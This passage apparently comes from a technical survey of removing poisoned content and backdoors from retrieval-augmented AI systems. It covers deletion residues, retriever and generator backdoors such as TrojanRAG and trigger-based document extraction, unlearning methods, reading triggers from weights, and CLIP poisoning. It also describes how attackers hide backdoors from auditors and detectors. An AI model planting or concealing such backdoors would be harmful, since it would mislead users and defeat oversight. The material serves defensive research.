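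The paper's proposed remedy, restoring the old links around the deleted record, reportedly reduced the drift to 0.0012. This raises a further doubt because, by the formula above, drift that low would require a replacement only 0.006 away from the deleted record, and repairing links can't add such a record to the store.

Someone who compares results from before and after a deletion can tell that a record has disappeared. But in these trials the record was the top result before it was deleted, so the observer could already have read it. Culatana and Li say that an observer who sees only the returned results does no better than chance, and they regard the continued use of deleted vectors as a matter for auditors.

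The links in an HNSW index may still carry some trace of a deleted record. One could test this by comparing a soft-deleted index with several indexes built without the record, each in a different random order. The rebuilt indexes would differ from one another by chance, so only a larger difference between them and the soft-deleted index would count as residual influence. Mukkuzhi and colleagues say that nobody can observe the state a deployed system would be in if a record had never been inserted, but this comparison was possible in their main experiment, which they ran on their own computers with invented records.

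### Summaries, captions and cached answers

Deleting a file and its vector doesn't remove what other software has made from them. In the travel example, a model may have written a weekly digest that repeats the 900-euro limit. If the forged notice was a photograph, the store may also hold a caption and the text a scanner extracted from it. Some assistants cache answers and reuse them for similar questions, so a cached "900 euros" can reach an employee without any retrieval. An assistant with long-term memory may also have saved 900 euros as this employee's limit.

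*Amnesia by Design, Memory By Necessity* (Bakkali and Merimi, 2026) organises deletion into five levels. The paper is a formal proposal and contains no experiments. The right-hand column applies the five levels to the forged page.

| Level | What has to go | In the travel example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The stored object | The file, page images and extracted text |
| 2 | Its representations | The embedding and its node in the graph |
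| 3 | Knowledge built from it | The digest, which a model has to rewrite |
| 4 | Its effect on weights | What a generator learned from the page in fine-tuning |
| 5 | Remaining doubt | A test that limits how much anyone could still recover |

Completing one level of deletion doesn't complete the next. Bakkali and Merimi call the first two levels standard database operations and say that current document systems rarely go beyond them. The experiments with ChromaDB show that even level 2 is often incomplete, because soft deletion leaves the embedding in place.

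Level 3 is difficult because a digest mixes many sources. Deleting it would also lose the correct information, so a model has to rewrite it without the forged page. If each week's digest builds on the previous one, rewriting only the latest can bring the false limit back from last week's version. The operator has to go back to the last digest written before the forged page arrived and redo every later one. Bakkali and Merimi only conjecture that rewriting removes all trace of a document if no other part of the system has kept information from it. They say this condition doesn't hold for such systems in general.

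For level 5 they define a score:

forgetting fidelity = 1 − (leakage after deletion) / (leakage before deletion)

Leakage is how much the remaining data reveals about the deleted item. A score of 1 means that nothing is left. In practice, auditors have to estimate leakage by attacking the system, so a certificate is only as reliable as the attacks used to test it. The vectors of the intensive-care notes would have passed a test with the standard version of Vec2Text, but the retrained version gave a worse result.

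Errors can also build up in such a memory. Let p be the probability that an incoming document contains an error, and c the probability that the system's checks accept a document that does. After n documents, the probability that at least one error has entered the memory is

1 − (1 − p·c)^n

If one document in 100 is wrong and the checks miss one error in ten, the chance that at least one error has been accepted is 63 per cent after 1,000 documents. This assumes that errors are independent, and an attacker who learns what the checks accept could succeed much sooner. An accepted error does harm only when the system retrieves it and relies on it. But if the system stores conclusions drawn from it, the error can spread into records that contain no reference to the original document.

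### Facts that other messages imply

Even when an operator removes a message and everything derived from it, other messages may together reveal what it said. *MEMCUT* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests this for assistants with long-term memory, using 456 secrets written into fifteen long invented conversations. In one, the user has told the assistant that the company hired a firm owned by the finance director's wife. Other messages reveal this only in combination: a contract names the firm, a company filing names its owner, messages about a dinner show whom she is married to, and a staff list gives his job.

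Let X be the set of deleted messages, D the messages that state the secret, and S any smallest group of other messages that is enough to infer it. The assistant's memory has forgotten the secret if

X contains all of D, and X contains at least one message from every S

There were about 16 such groups per secret. Deleting three well-chosen messages besides D was enough on average to break all the groups, and deleting five was always enough.

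The researchers compared three deletion procedures. S0 deletes only the messages that state the secret, together with any summaries made from them. S1 then uses the user's deletion request as a search query, retrieves 20 further messages and deletes the ten that rank highest. S2 retrieves the same 20 but has a language model choose which ten to delete.

After each procedure, a model answered a multiple-choice question about the secret and could decline to answer. In the "native" test, the model received what the assistant's own search found. In the "residual" test, it received everything still in memory that came from the annotated evidence. The table gives the percentage of secrets recovered, as a range over four language models. Two of the five memory designs store the conversations word for word, and the other three also write summaries or notes.

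| Memory design | S0, native | S0, residual | S2, native | S2, residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single messages, word for word | 57–60 | 96–99 | 8–11 | 41–46 |
| Whole sessions, word for word | 17–29 | 97–99 | 4–11 | 54–64 |
| MemoryBank | 40–44 | 93–99 | 13–17 | 72–76 |
| Nemori | 53–65 | 85–94 | 25–33 | 52–57 |
| LightMem | 63–77 | 89–94 | 20–23 | 39–43 |

S1 left 48 to 86 per cent of the secrets recoverable in the residual test, so the language model's choice in S2 helped. Still, someone who only questioned the assistant would badly underestimate what remained. When single messages were stored word for word, S2 cut the native rate to about one in ten, but the evidence for more than four in ten secrets survived. The residual test is demanding because it gives the model exactly the relevant messages, which an outsider would first have to find. An administrator who can read the whole memory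 could find them, and so could a user whose question happens to retrieve them.

The main obstacle is finding the messages to delete. The 20 retrieved messages contained only about half of the evidence, because many irrelevant messages resembled the deletion request more closely. One test covered 144 of the secrets, using one of the language models and single stored messages. Deleting all 20 instead of ten lowered residual recovery by only 1.4 percentage points and removed ten more unrelated messages per secret. Choosing ten from a pool of 60 lowered it by 12.5 points and removed fewer unrelated messages. Secrets that depended on a chain of people and companies, like the one about the finance director, were the hardest to remove. Following the names from message to message might work better than searching by similarity, but the researchers didn't test this.

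These figures depend on Zhang and colleagues having recorded which messages each summary came from, so that deleting a message also deleted the summaries made from it. In a system without such records, a summary that states the secret outright could survive S0.

### Secrecy and later answers

The reason for a deletion determines what an operator has to remove, since the aim may be to make a personnel file unreadable everywhere or to stop a forged page from influencing answers.

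| What remains | Risk to secrecy | Effect on later answers |
|---|---|---|
| Soft-deleted vector | Partial recovery by someone who can read the files | None directly, because the filter keeps the item out of the context |
| Links in the graph | No recovery of content shown | Searches may miss genuine items after many deletions in one region |
| Old backup | Possibly the full text | None until somebody restores it |
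| Summary, caption or extracted text | Open to anyone whose search retrieves it | Can repeat the false claim |
| Cached answer | Open to anyone who asks a similar question | Repeats the false claim until the cache expires |
| Other messages that imply the fact | Open to anyone who can combine them | Can support the false claim if they rely on it |

After a poisoning attack, the digest, the captions and the cached answers are the most urgent to remove. The forged page's vector can stay until the next rebuild because the generator never receives it. For a personnel file, the vector and the backups matter as much as the summaries, even if the assistant's answers no longer contain anything from the file.

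Records of where each summary came from serve both purposes, but an operator has to start keeping them before anything goes wrong. A list of past deletions is also useful, because restoring an old backup brings back the forged page. The list should identify items by number, not content, or it becomes another copy of what the company was supposed to delete.

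## Backdoors in retriever and generator weights, and unlearning them

Suppose the company has deleted the forged page, rewritten the digest, cleared the cache and rebuilt the index, but some employees still get the answer 900. The source of the error is no longer in the store, so the fault must be in the weights of the retriever or the generator. The company probably downloaded both models rather than training them from scratch, and perhaps fine-tuned them on a public dataset, so it inherited whatever an earlier trainer or a poisoned example had put in the weights.

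### Backdoors in the retriever

Cheng, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *TrojanRAG*, trained a retriever so that a question containing a trigger fetches texts that the attacker has added to the store. They left the generator unchanged, so inspecting it would not reveal the backdoor. Some triggers were rare strings such as "cf", which only the attacker would type, and others were ordinary phrases such as "Can you tell me?", which innocent users would type without knowing they were triggers. On Natural Questions, with Vicuna as the generator, the system gave exactly the attacker's answer 90 per cent of the time for the rare strings and 89 per cent for the ordinary phrases, compared with 5 per cent for a clean system.

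Deleting the planted texts stops these answers, but the retriever still places every triggered question in the same region of the vector space. If the attacker uploads another text that lands in that region, the backdoor should work again.

*Backdoor in the Loop* (Xu, Hua and Xiao, 2026) describes an attack in which the attacker publishes a retriever and the victim downloads it to index a clean collection, so there is no planted text to delete. The target is an agentic system in which a language model searches several times and decides after each search whether it has enough evidence to answer. The attacker controls only the ranking, not the language model or the documents.

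The backdoor can serve three purposes. It can push useful evidence out of the results, so that the model answers wrongly. It can keep one existing document in the results of every search, as in case (c) of the travel example, where the retriever keeps returning the genuine rule for intercontinental trips. Or it can return passages that make the model keep searching, which wastes the victim's time and computing power.

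For the first purpose, Xu and colleagues trained two retrievers, E5 and Contriever, with the triggers "author", "how" and "##". They scored answers by F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 100. On questions from HotpotQA, the original E5 scored 55.5, while the version backdoored with "author" scored 54.0 without the trigger and 25.6 with it. Across all combinations of retriever, trigger and question set, the trigger lowered scores by 18.8 to 30.9 points, while scores on questions without it changed by less than 2 points. An ordinary accuracy test would probably include a word as common as "how", but not "##".

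The trigger keeps working even when the model rewrites its searches because this system sends the user's original question along with each new query. A system that sent only the rewritten query might drop the trigger by accident.

Other retriever backdoors have less visible triggers. Xu and colleagues cite one triggered by natural grammatical errors and another that links all questions on a chosen topic to a document with a planted instruction. Tran and colleagues describe BiasRAG, which poisons the query encoder during pre-training so that it places certain questions close to prejudiced ideas about a demographic group.

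Replacing a downloaded retriever is often simpler than unlearning its backdoor. The company can take an encoder from a source it trusts and recompute all the embeddings. This is slow for a large store but doesn't require knowing the trigger. Unlearning is more attractive when the company has paid to adapt the retriever to its own documents, because replacing it would lose that work.

### Backdoors in the generator

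As Tran and colleagues describe it, BALD works like case (b), where the words "spring edition" in a staff newsletter make the generator answer 900, except that BALD's trigger causes unsafe behaviour. The user doesn't have to type anything unusual, because any question that retrieves the passage containing the trigger produces the attacker's result. If the trigger is a phrase that already occurs in the company's documents, the attacker doesn't need to write to the store either.

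A backdoor in the generator can also leak documents from the store. In *Data Extraction Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Backdoors*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2024) added poisoned examples to a generator's fine-tuning data so that a trigger word in the question makes it print the retrieved documents. They assumed that the store and retriever were clean. In a hospital's assistant, those documents could be patient records, and once the backdoor was in place, the attacker would only need permission to ask questions.

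The researchers tested three open models on four sets of medical questions, with poisoned examples making up 5 per cent of the fine-tuning data. The backdoor made Gemma-2B-IT repeat documents word for word in 94.1 per cent of attacks on average. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the rate was above 98 per cent on three question sets but only 30.6 per cent on the fourth. A second version, which paraphrases the documents and so gets past filters that look for copied text, worked 63.6 per cent of the time on Gemma.

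They also tried to extract the documents without a backdoor, by adding to the question an instruction to repeat the context. This succeeded in at most 1 per cent of attempts on Gemma, and fine-tuning made Llama less responsive to such requests on most question sets. So a company may test its assistant with the usual extraction prompts, see them fail, and wrongly conclude that the document store is safe. As with other privacy attacks, there is no planted document to delete.

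### Raising the loss on triggered examples

Suppose the company has found out that "spring edition" is the trigger and has the poisoned fine-tuning examples. The usual way to remove the backdoor is gradient ascent on those examples, combined with ordinary training on clean ones. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) gives the objective that training minimises:

L(w) = average over clean examples of CE(x, y) − average over poisoned examples of CE(x_t, y*)

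Here w stands for the weights, x for a clean input, y for its correct answer, x_t for an input with the trigger, and y* for the attacker's answer. CE, the cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the stated answer, so it is near zero when the model is confident of that answer. The first term keeps ordinary answers correct. Because of the minus sign, the second term lowers the probability of "900" after "spring edition".

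Training can always improve the second term further. If the probability of "900" falls from 0.98 to 0.01, the cross-entropy rises from 0.02 to 4.6, and the backdoor is practically gone. Lowering the probability to 0.0001 raises the cross-entropy to 9.2, which improves the term just as much, although the model's answers hardly change. Training can therefore keep altering the weights until it damages something else.

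*Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) reports this pattern for CLIP. Gradient ascent on real triggered examples removed even robust backdoors at first, but it was unstable, and further training made the results worse. When the researchers had only an estimate of the trigger, gradient ascent often removed the backdoor but greatly reduced clean accuracy.

### How the trigger can move

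The formula also doesn't specify what the model should answer in place of 900. Probabilities add up to 1, so whatever the attacker's answer loses must go to other answers, not necessarily the correct one. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Shift the Trigger*, studied this in text classifiers, models that sort texts into a few categories. They found that plain gradient ascent shifts the trigger's effect to other categories instead of eliminating the trigger, which they call trigger shifting.

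A test can fail to reveal a backdoor. Suppose a classifier sorts employees' emails into travel, payroll and computer support, and a backdoor makes it send every email with the trigger to payroll. The company tests the classifier with 300 triggered emails, 100 of each kind.

| | Before gradient ascent | After gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|
| Where triggered emails go | All to payroll | All to travel |
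| Attack success rate (travel and support emails sent to payroll) | 100% | 0% |
| Triggered emails sorted correctly | 33% | 33% |

The repair is perfect by the attack success rate, but the trigger still determines where an email goes. The company would notice this only if it also counted how many triggered inputs get the right answer. With the same fault, the travel assistant might answer 700 euros. The attack success rate would then be zero, because it counts only answers of 900 euros, but the employee would still be misinformed.

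*Don't Shift the Trigger* adds a penalty that changes during training and limits the strength of gradient ascent, so that the ascent stops before it overshoots. The paper reports that this removes backdoors and preserves the model's usefulness.

One can also name the right answer in the objective:

L(w) = average over clean examples of CE(x, y) + average over triggered examples of CE(x_t, y)

The second term now trains the model to give the correct answer y despite the trigger. Both terms have a minimum of zero, so training can converge, and the probability taken from 900 goes to 400. This method requires a correct answer for every triggered example. If the company knows the trigger, it can easily supply these answers by inserting "spring edition" into clean examples and keeping their original answers.

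For a RAG system, there is another reason to prefer the version with correct answers. *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* found, in experiments with invented authors, that training a model to avoid certain content also made it worse at reading that content in a supplied passage. Gradient ascent on passages that contain "spring edition" might likewise leave the generator unable to use the newsletter, whereas training on the correct answer gives it practice at the reading the company needs. None of the work discussed here compares the two objectives for this purpose.

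Training a model on correct answers doesn't always remove a backdoor either. A backdoored model often reacts to patterns that the attacker never used, and *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) tested whether training on these alternative triggers helps remove the backdoor from image classifiers. The researchers searched each model for alternative triggers, fine-tuned it on images that combined these with the correct labels, and then searched again. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, the attack success rate after unlearning stayed above 95 per cent for three of the attacks in both network designs tested. The success rate of a fourth attack fell to about the level of chance on CIFAR-10 but remained high on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes. The researchers think a backdoor responds to a range of internal patterns, so a new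 search can find another after one is suppressed.

This matters to a company that doesn't know the original trigger and works from an approximation found by searching. The company might fail to block even the approximation, and if it does block it, the backdoor might still remain.

### Removing one backdoor by training against another

Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) report a more hopeful result for language models in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*. They trained several backdoors into the same model, removed one, and measured the effect on the others, which were not in the removal data.

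The experiments used six models: Qwen3 with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, Llama 3 with 1 and 8 billion, and Gaperon, a French-English family, with about 1 and 8 billion. Each of the eight backdoors had its own trigger of three rare words, such as "Toska Meraki Tartle". Two switched the output to French or German, two made the model describe something positive or negative, two put the output in all capitals or all lower case, and two made the model write "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE".

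To remove a backdoor, the researchers inserted its trigger into 1 per cent of a set of ordinary web texts, 25 to 50 words from the beginning, and trained the model to continue with the original text. This applies the objective with correct answers to next-word prediction. Each removal took 20 training steps of 1,024 texts, so it needed only about 200 triggered texts. A control run on the same kind of data without triggers left all the backdoors working, so ordinary further training can't explain the results.

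In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the German backdoor or either of the backdoors that changed capitals also suppressed the French one, but removing the "Bob" backdoor left it almost untouched. The two fixed-sentence backdoors were the hardest to remove indirectly, as they were in all the models. Their average attack success rate stayed near 100 per cent after the researchers removed other kinds of backdoors.

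To explain the differences, Bouger and colleagues measured how far each removal changed the model's internal activations. Let s_b(j) be the average change in component j of the network when they remove backdoor b, measured on texts that contain b's trigger. Let s_c(j) be the change in the same component, on the same texts, when they remove a different backdoor c instead. The distance between the two removals is

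distance(c, b) = Σ over all components j of | s_c(j) − s_b(j) |

When the distance was small, removing c also suppressed b. The rank correlation between the distance and the remaining attack success rate, which would be 1 if both always rose together, averaged 0.88 to 0.95 in the Qwen and Llama models. b kept working at full strength until the distance fell below a threshold, then failed within a few training steps. Stopping the removal slightly too early may therefore leave the other backdoors at full strength.

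The Gaperon models had acquired their language backdoors during pre-training, long before the researchers added the other six. In the larger model, removing one language backdoor also removed the other, and removing the lower-case backdoor weakened both. Removing a backdoor from one stage of training can therefore weaken backdoors from another, although the correlation in this model was lower, at 0.72.

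Bouger and colleagues propose a defence based on this. A company that suspects an unknown backdoor would train harmless backdoors of its own into the model, then remove them and hope that the unknown one goes too. It could not use the distance measure to check whether this worked, because calculating s_b requires having already removed b, which requires knowing its trigger.

The tests also favour the defence. All eight triggers consisted of three uncommon words, so the model may have learned to ignore strange groups of three words in general, as Bouger and colleagues point out. "Spring edition" is a common phrase, and a backdoor that produces the answer 900 is more like the ones that produced fixed sentences, which resisted the defence, than the ones that changed the language.

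Xu and colleagues also found that a limited cycle of adding and removing a second backdoor made their retriever look cleaner to detectors while the original backdoor still worked. A better detector score after this treatment is therefore not evidence that the retriever has been repaired.

### When the company has found only some of the poisoned examples

A company rarely has the complete list of poisoned examples. Suppose an attacker placed 250 of them in the fine-tuning data and an audit finds 150. Even if the company deletes these and retrains the generator from a clean starting point, which is the most thorough unlearning method, the new model will still train on the other 100.

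Under exact unlearning, the forget set F contains the 150 known poisoned examples, and the procedure must produce a model distributed like A(T without F). Retraining meets this definition perfectly, but T without F still contains the other 100 poisoned examples, so the retrained model also has the backdoor. Privacy requests don't have this problem because the person who asks for deletion can say which records are meant. Corrective unlearning, a term Goel and colleagues introduced in 2024, instead aims for the model trained without all 250 poisoned examples.

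Whether 100 poisoned examples are enough for a working backdoor depends on the attack. *Δ-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites a result by Goel and colleagues in which retraining without a random half of the poisoned images failed to remove even a simple backdoor. A large dataset won't necessarily dilute the effect of 100 poisoned examples either. According to research that Bouger and colleagues cite, the number needed to attack a language model is nearly constant, whatever the model's size.

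Standard unlearning methods have the same difficulty because most of them preserve the model's behaviour on the retain set, which here includes the undiscovered poison. In Goel and colleagues' tests, two well-known methods had even limited success only when at least 80 per cent of the poisoned data was known. That would mean finding 200 of the 250 examples.

Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024), in *Potion*, avoid the problem by not training on the retain set at all. They build on a method called Selective Synaptic Dampening, which estimates how important each weight is to the known poison and to the training data as a whole. Let I_F be the first estimate and I_T the second. The rule for each weight w is:

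If I_F > α · I_T, multiply w by the smaller of 1 and λ · I_T / I_F. Otherwise leave w unchanged.

α sets how much more important a weight must be to the poison than to the data as a whole before the method changes it, and λ sets how strongly the method shrinks it. If α is 5, λ is 1, and a weight is eight times as important to the poison as to the data as a whole, the method reduces the weight to an eighth of its value. The data used to compute I_T includes the 100 undiscovered examples, but in a set of 50,000 they barely change the average, so they don't stop the method from shrinking the weights that carry the backdoor.

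The original method often damaged the model because it treated harmless weights as suspicious when their estimated I_T was wrongly close to zero. Potion's calculation produces fewer extreme values. Potion also chooses its settings without knowing how much poison there is. It gradually increases the strength of unlearning and measures how far accuracy falls on the known poison, then uses this as a proxy for the unknown poison, with a safety margin.

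Schoepf and colleagues tested image classifiers with 0.2, 1 or 2 per cent of the training images poisoned, and varied how much of the poison was known, from a single image to all of it. They counted a triggered test image as healed only if the model assigned it to its true class, so trigger shifting did not count as success.

| Method | Triggered images healed | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining without the known poison | 40.68% | Not reported |
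| Selective Synaptic Dampening | 83.41% | 5.68% |
| Potion | 93.72% | 1.41% |

Retraining, the ideal for a privacy request, did by far the worst. The proxy's weakness is that it relies on known and unknown poison behaving alike, which is plausible when one attacker used one trigger. If the 100 undiscovered examples came from a second attacker with a different trigger, a method guided by the 150 known ones would be unlikely to change the right weights.

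A different approach is to find more of the poison before unlearning it. The Δ-Influence method that Li and colleagues propose starts from one wrongly classified test image, much as RAGForensics starts from one reported wrong answer, but it searches the training data instead of the retrieval store. For each training example it estimates the influence on the wrong prediction:

influence = −∇L(test)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(training example)

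L is the loss, and its gradient ∇L is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises the loss fastest. H describes how the loss curves around the trained weights. Roughly, an example has a large influence if training on it moved the weights in a direction that strongly affects the loss on this test image.

Selecting images by influence alone flagged too many clean ones and missed poisoned ones. Li and colleagues therefore recalculate influence after randomly relabelling, blurring, rotating or recolouring the test image. These changes break the link between the trigger and the attacker's label, so the influence of poisoned examples drops each time, while that of clean examples doesn't change consistently. The method flags an example if its influence drops sharply after nearly all the changes.

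Tests on three attacks combined it with five ways of unlearning the flagged images. The best way depended on the quality of the list. Methods that edit the weights or use gradient ascent worked when the list was fairly accurate, but greatly reduced the model's accuracy when the list contained many clean images. Retraining, and continuing to train on the remaining data, tolerated such mistakes much better. Retraining is therefore a good choice when the list is nearly complete, even if it contains errors, but a poor one when the list is incomplete.

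*Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk et al., 2024) is more pessimistic. According to Li and colleagues' summary, existing unlearning algorithms failed against an attack called Witches' Brew even when given every poisoned example, and only retraining without any of them worked. Witches' Brew changes images imperceptibly and leaves their labels correct, so there is no wrong label that an algorithm could be trained to reject.

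Later results limit that conclusion but do not overturn it. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* presents the success of gradient ascent on CLIP as contrary to Pawelczyk and colleagues' finding, but that result concerns a different model and backdoors with a trigger. *MUBox* (Li, Thuraisingham and Wei, 2025) compared 23 unlearning methods on image classifiers, with all the poisoned examples known. How well a method removed the poison varied considerably with the type of attack, and methods that had won competitions or appeared at leading conferences were not consistently good across tasks. A company should therefore test a removal method against the kind of poison it has found rather than rely on the method's general reputation.

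All the corrective methods above were developed for image classifiers. Their basic difficulty, a retain set that still contains poison, also applies to language models, but the figures don't carry over. A generator has billions of weights instead of millions and no fixed list of classes, and blurring and rotating have no obvious equivalent for text.

### Reading the trigger from the weights

If the company could identify the trigger, it would no longer need the 100 missing examples. It could make new ones by inserting the trigger into clean text, or search the training data for the phrase. Two papers from November 2026 present attempts to extract such information from the weights of a fine-tuned language model.

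Khilar compares the suspect model with the base model from which somebody fine-tuned it. Let ΔW be the change that fine-tuning made to one of the model's weight matrices, and x(k) the vector that the word or word piece k produces at that point in the base model. The score

σ(k) = ‖ ΔW · x(k) ‖

measures how strongly the change acts on k. A model that has learned to watch for "ledger" should have an unusually high score for it. By itself, however, this ranking says little about a backdoor, because every fine-tune of the same base model tends to amplify the same words. The scores of two unrelated, clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore standardises each score with the mean μ(k) and standard deviation s(k) from a group of clean fine-tunes:

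z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

The word with the highest z is the candidate trigger word. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 words and word pieces. It identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors that Khilar counts in the main result, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium. The method never runs the suspect model, which is useful if the model might do harm when someone enters the trigger by accident.

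The auditor needs the weights of the suspect model, the weights of the base model and about five clean fine-tunes of that base. The fine-tunes don't have to be trained on the same task. A company that rents its generator through an interface has none of these. The method also wouldn't suit a backdoor already in the base model, like Gaperon's language backdoors, because the comparison would subtract it.

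Knowing where the trigger is in the weights is also not enough to remove it. After Khilar restored the base model's values for every weight the method had scanned, the attack success rate was still 0.97. The scanned weights contain a trace of the trigger, but other parts of the network can produce the behaviour without it. The scan can help with building triggered examples, but removing the backdoor still requires training.

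An attacker who expects this audit can defeat it in two ways. The attacker can place the backdoor beyond the layers that the method scans and disguise the other layers, after which the method found none of 16 triggers. The attacker can also train the model against the statistic itself, which reduced recovery from two out of two to none, with an attack success rate of 1.00 and no loss of clean accuracy. The tests also used small models, with well under a billion parameters, and an artificial task about capital cities.

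*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) uses a larger model, Qwen3.5-4B, and mostly looks for the hidden behaviour instead of the trigger. Its best method takes the difference in weights, extracts the directions in which fine-tuning changed the model most, and translates these into a ranked list of words with a matrix that estimates how each direction affects the output. If a backdoor makes the model talk about whales, "whale" should be near the top of the list.

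The method ranked a word for the backdoor among its first ten in 11 of 12 settings. The backdoors tested were a fixed reply, a topic slipped into normal answers, compliance with harmful requests and a negative view of one person. The method needs the suspect and base models but no collection of clean fine-tunes. The ranking only serves to compare methods, because the researchers knew which word to look for. A real auditor would have to read the lists and judge which words look out of place, and "900" might not stand out in a model fine-tuned on expense rules.

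Another method in the same study looks for words the model became more sensitive to during fine-tuning. It ranked the trigger first or second for some of the backdoors, but ranked it just as high in a control model trained on the same prompts with normal answers. A high rank therefore shows only that a phrase was prominent in training. For example, "spring edition" might rank high because a company fine-tuned its model on a lot of newsletters. The auditor must still test whether the phrase changes the model's behaviour.

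Petrowitsch and colleagues also tried to hide the backdoors. Training a model to behave like its base on ordinary text defeated the methods that compare outputs or activations, but not the best weight-based method. Other changes hid the backdoor only from the weight-based methods. An auditor with full access should therefore use at least one method of each kind. Both November papers studied language models that generate text, and the approach has not yet been tested on a retriever's encoders.

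### Triggers inside retrieved passages

For a RAG system, it matters a great deal where researchers put the trigger when they tested an attack or a repair. In case (b), "spring edition" is in the middle of a newsletter, between other passages, and not in the user's question.

| Work | System tested | Where the trigger was |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | RAG, backdoor in the retriever | User's question |
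| Xu and colleagues | Agentic search, backdoor in the retriever | User's question, repeated in every search |
| Peng and colleagues | RAG, backdoor in the generator | User's question |
| BALD, as described by Tran and colleagues | RAG, backdoor in the generator | Retrieved evidence |
| Zhao and colleagues | Removal from text classifiers | The text to be classified |
| Bouger and colleagues | Removal from language models without retrieval | End of an ordinary web text, just before the output |
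| Schoepf and colleagues; both image studies by Li and colleagues and by Li and colleagues | Removal from image classifiers | No text involved |
| Khilar | Reading the weights of language models | Beginning of a short question |
| Petrowitsch and colleagues | Reading the weights of a language model | User's prompt, as a rare string or a topic |

BALD, an attack, is the only entry in the table with its trigger in retrieved evidence. None of the removal methods was tested with a trigger inside a long retrieved passage. Bouger and colleagues came closest, since their triggers followed ordinary text rather than a user's question. But their models had to respond immediately after the trigger, whereas a RAG generator processes the rest of that passage, several others and often the question before answering.

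A removal could fail under these conditions in a way that short prompts don't reveal. If all the removal examples have "spring edition" in the question, the model may learn to ignore the phrase there but still react to it in a document. A backdoor that works in short prompts may also be too weak to work among several hundred words of other text, in which case the company would be fixing a fault that doesn't affect its users.

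The company can prepare for both by building its removal examples in the form that its generator receives. It would take real sets of retrieved passages, insert the trigger at different places in one passage in each set, and train on the answer that the passages support. Some examples should have the trigger in the question, and others should have no trigger. The newsletter can stay in the store and serve as a good test afterwards. Its text contains both "spring edition" and the limit of 400 euros, and the generator should answer 400.

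## Removing backdoors from image-text encoders

If the company's store contains photographs, its retriever probably uses an image-text encoder such as CLIP, and the backdoor may be in that encoder. Suppose an attacker has trained the encoder to embed every picture with a small striped patch close to texts about the travel policy. Anyone who can upload a picture with that patch can then get it into the model's context for a question about the travel limit, whatever else the picture shows.

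### How a picture becomes tied to a text

CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder. Training processes a batch of N matching image-text pairs at a time. Let u_i be the vector of image i and v_i the vector of its caption, both scaled to length 1. The contrastive loss is

L_CLIP = −1/(2N) · Σ_i [ log( e^(u_i·v_i/t) / Σ_k e^(u_i·v_k/t) ) + log( e^(u_i·v_i/t) / Σ_k e^(u_k·v_i/t) ) ]

The first fraction is the probability of picking the right caption for image i from the batch, and the second is the probability of picking the right image for caption i. The temperature t sets how strongly differences in similarity affect these probabilities. Suppose an image in a batch of two has an inner product of 0.3 with its own caption and 0.1 with the other, and t is 0.1. The exponentials are e³ ≈ 20.1 and e¹ ≈ 2.7, so the probability of picking the right caption is 0.88. Training raises this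 probability by moving matching pairs together and other pairs apart.

CLIP is trained to match each image with its caption, even if the caption is wrong. In *CleanCLIP*, Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023) added a trigger to 1,500 randomly chosen images out of about 3 million and replaced their captions with ones such as "a photo of a banana". The trigger was the only thing these images had in common, so the model could lower its loss by associating the trigger with the word "banana". To classify an image, CLIP compares it with a caption for each category and chooses the closest. When the trigger was added to test images from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories, the poisoned model classified about 99 per cent of them as bananas.

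An attacker can also leave the captions unchanged. When the researchers added the trigger only to pictures whose captions already mentioned bananas, the attack still succeeded 84 per cent of the time. A moderator who compared each picture with its caption would find no mismatch.

The backdoor's effect is visible in the image encoder alone. Bansal and colleagues compared 500 images with copies that carried a trigger. The average cosine similarity between an image and its copy was 0.80 in an unpoisoned CLIP model and 0.19 in the poisoned one. The poisoned encoder grouped the triggered copies together, mostly regardless of what they showed.

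### One encoder in two places

The multimodal model LLaVA-1.5 uses a large CLIP image encoder, according to *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026). A company that also searches its photographs with this encoder has two copies of the same weights, one in the retriever and one in the generator. A backdoor in these weights can change both which pictures the retriever adds to the context and what the language model receives from a picture, and repairing one copy doesn't repair the other.

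The risk to the generator is less certain than the risk to the retriever. Singh, Croce and Hein (2024), in *Perturb and Recover*, argue that a backdoor from poisoned image-caption pairs doesn't simply carry over to a multimodal model, because such a model uses only CLIP's image encoder and the backdoor has no effect without the text encoder. They don't report a test of this. The fall in similarity from 0.80 to 0.19 is a reason for some caution about their argument, since it occurred in the image encoder alone. The generator may receive distorted features for a triggered picture even if it never writes "banana". But Bansal and colleagues measured a single vector, and the generator receives a grid of vectors, so their result doesn't settle the question.

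### Fine-tuning on clean pairs

CleanCLIP, the method that Bansal and colleagues propose, continues training on pairs that the defender trusts. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger. The researchers used 100,000 clean pairs and trained with

L = λ_1 · L_CLIP + λ_2 · L_SS

The second term has the same form as the contrastive loss, but it matches each image with a distorted copy and each caption with a reworded copy. This is meant to make an image's embedding depend on its own content, which weakens the learned link between the trigger and the caption. After cleaning, the similarity between images and their triggered copies rose from 0.19 to about 0.7. Fine-tuning the image encoder on labelled images, without captions, raised the similarity to about 0.65.

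The original experiments tested four kinds of poisoning on ResNet-50, a convolutional image encoder. BadNet adds a small patch of noise, Blended lays a faint pattern over the whole picture, and WaNet warps the picture slightly. The fourth kind uses truthful captions.

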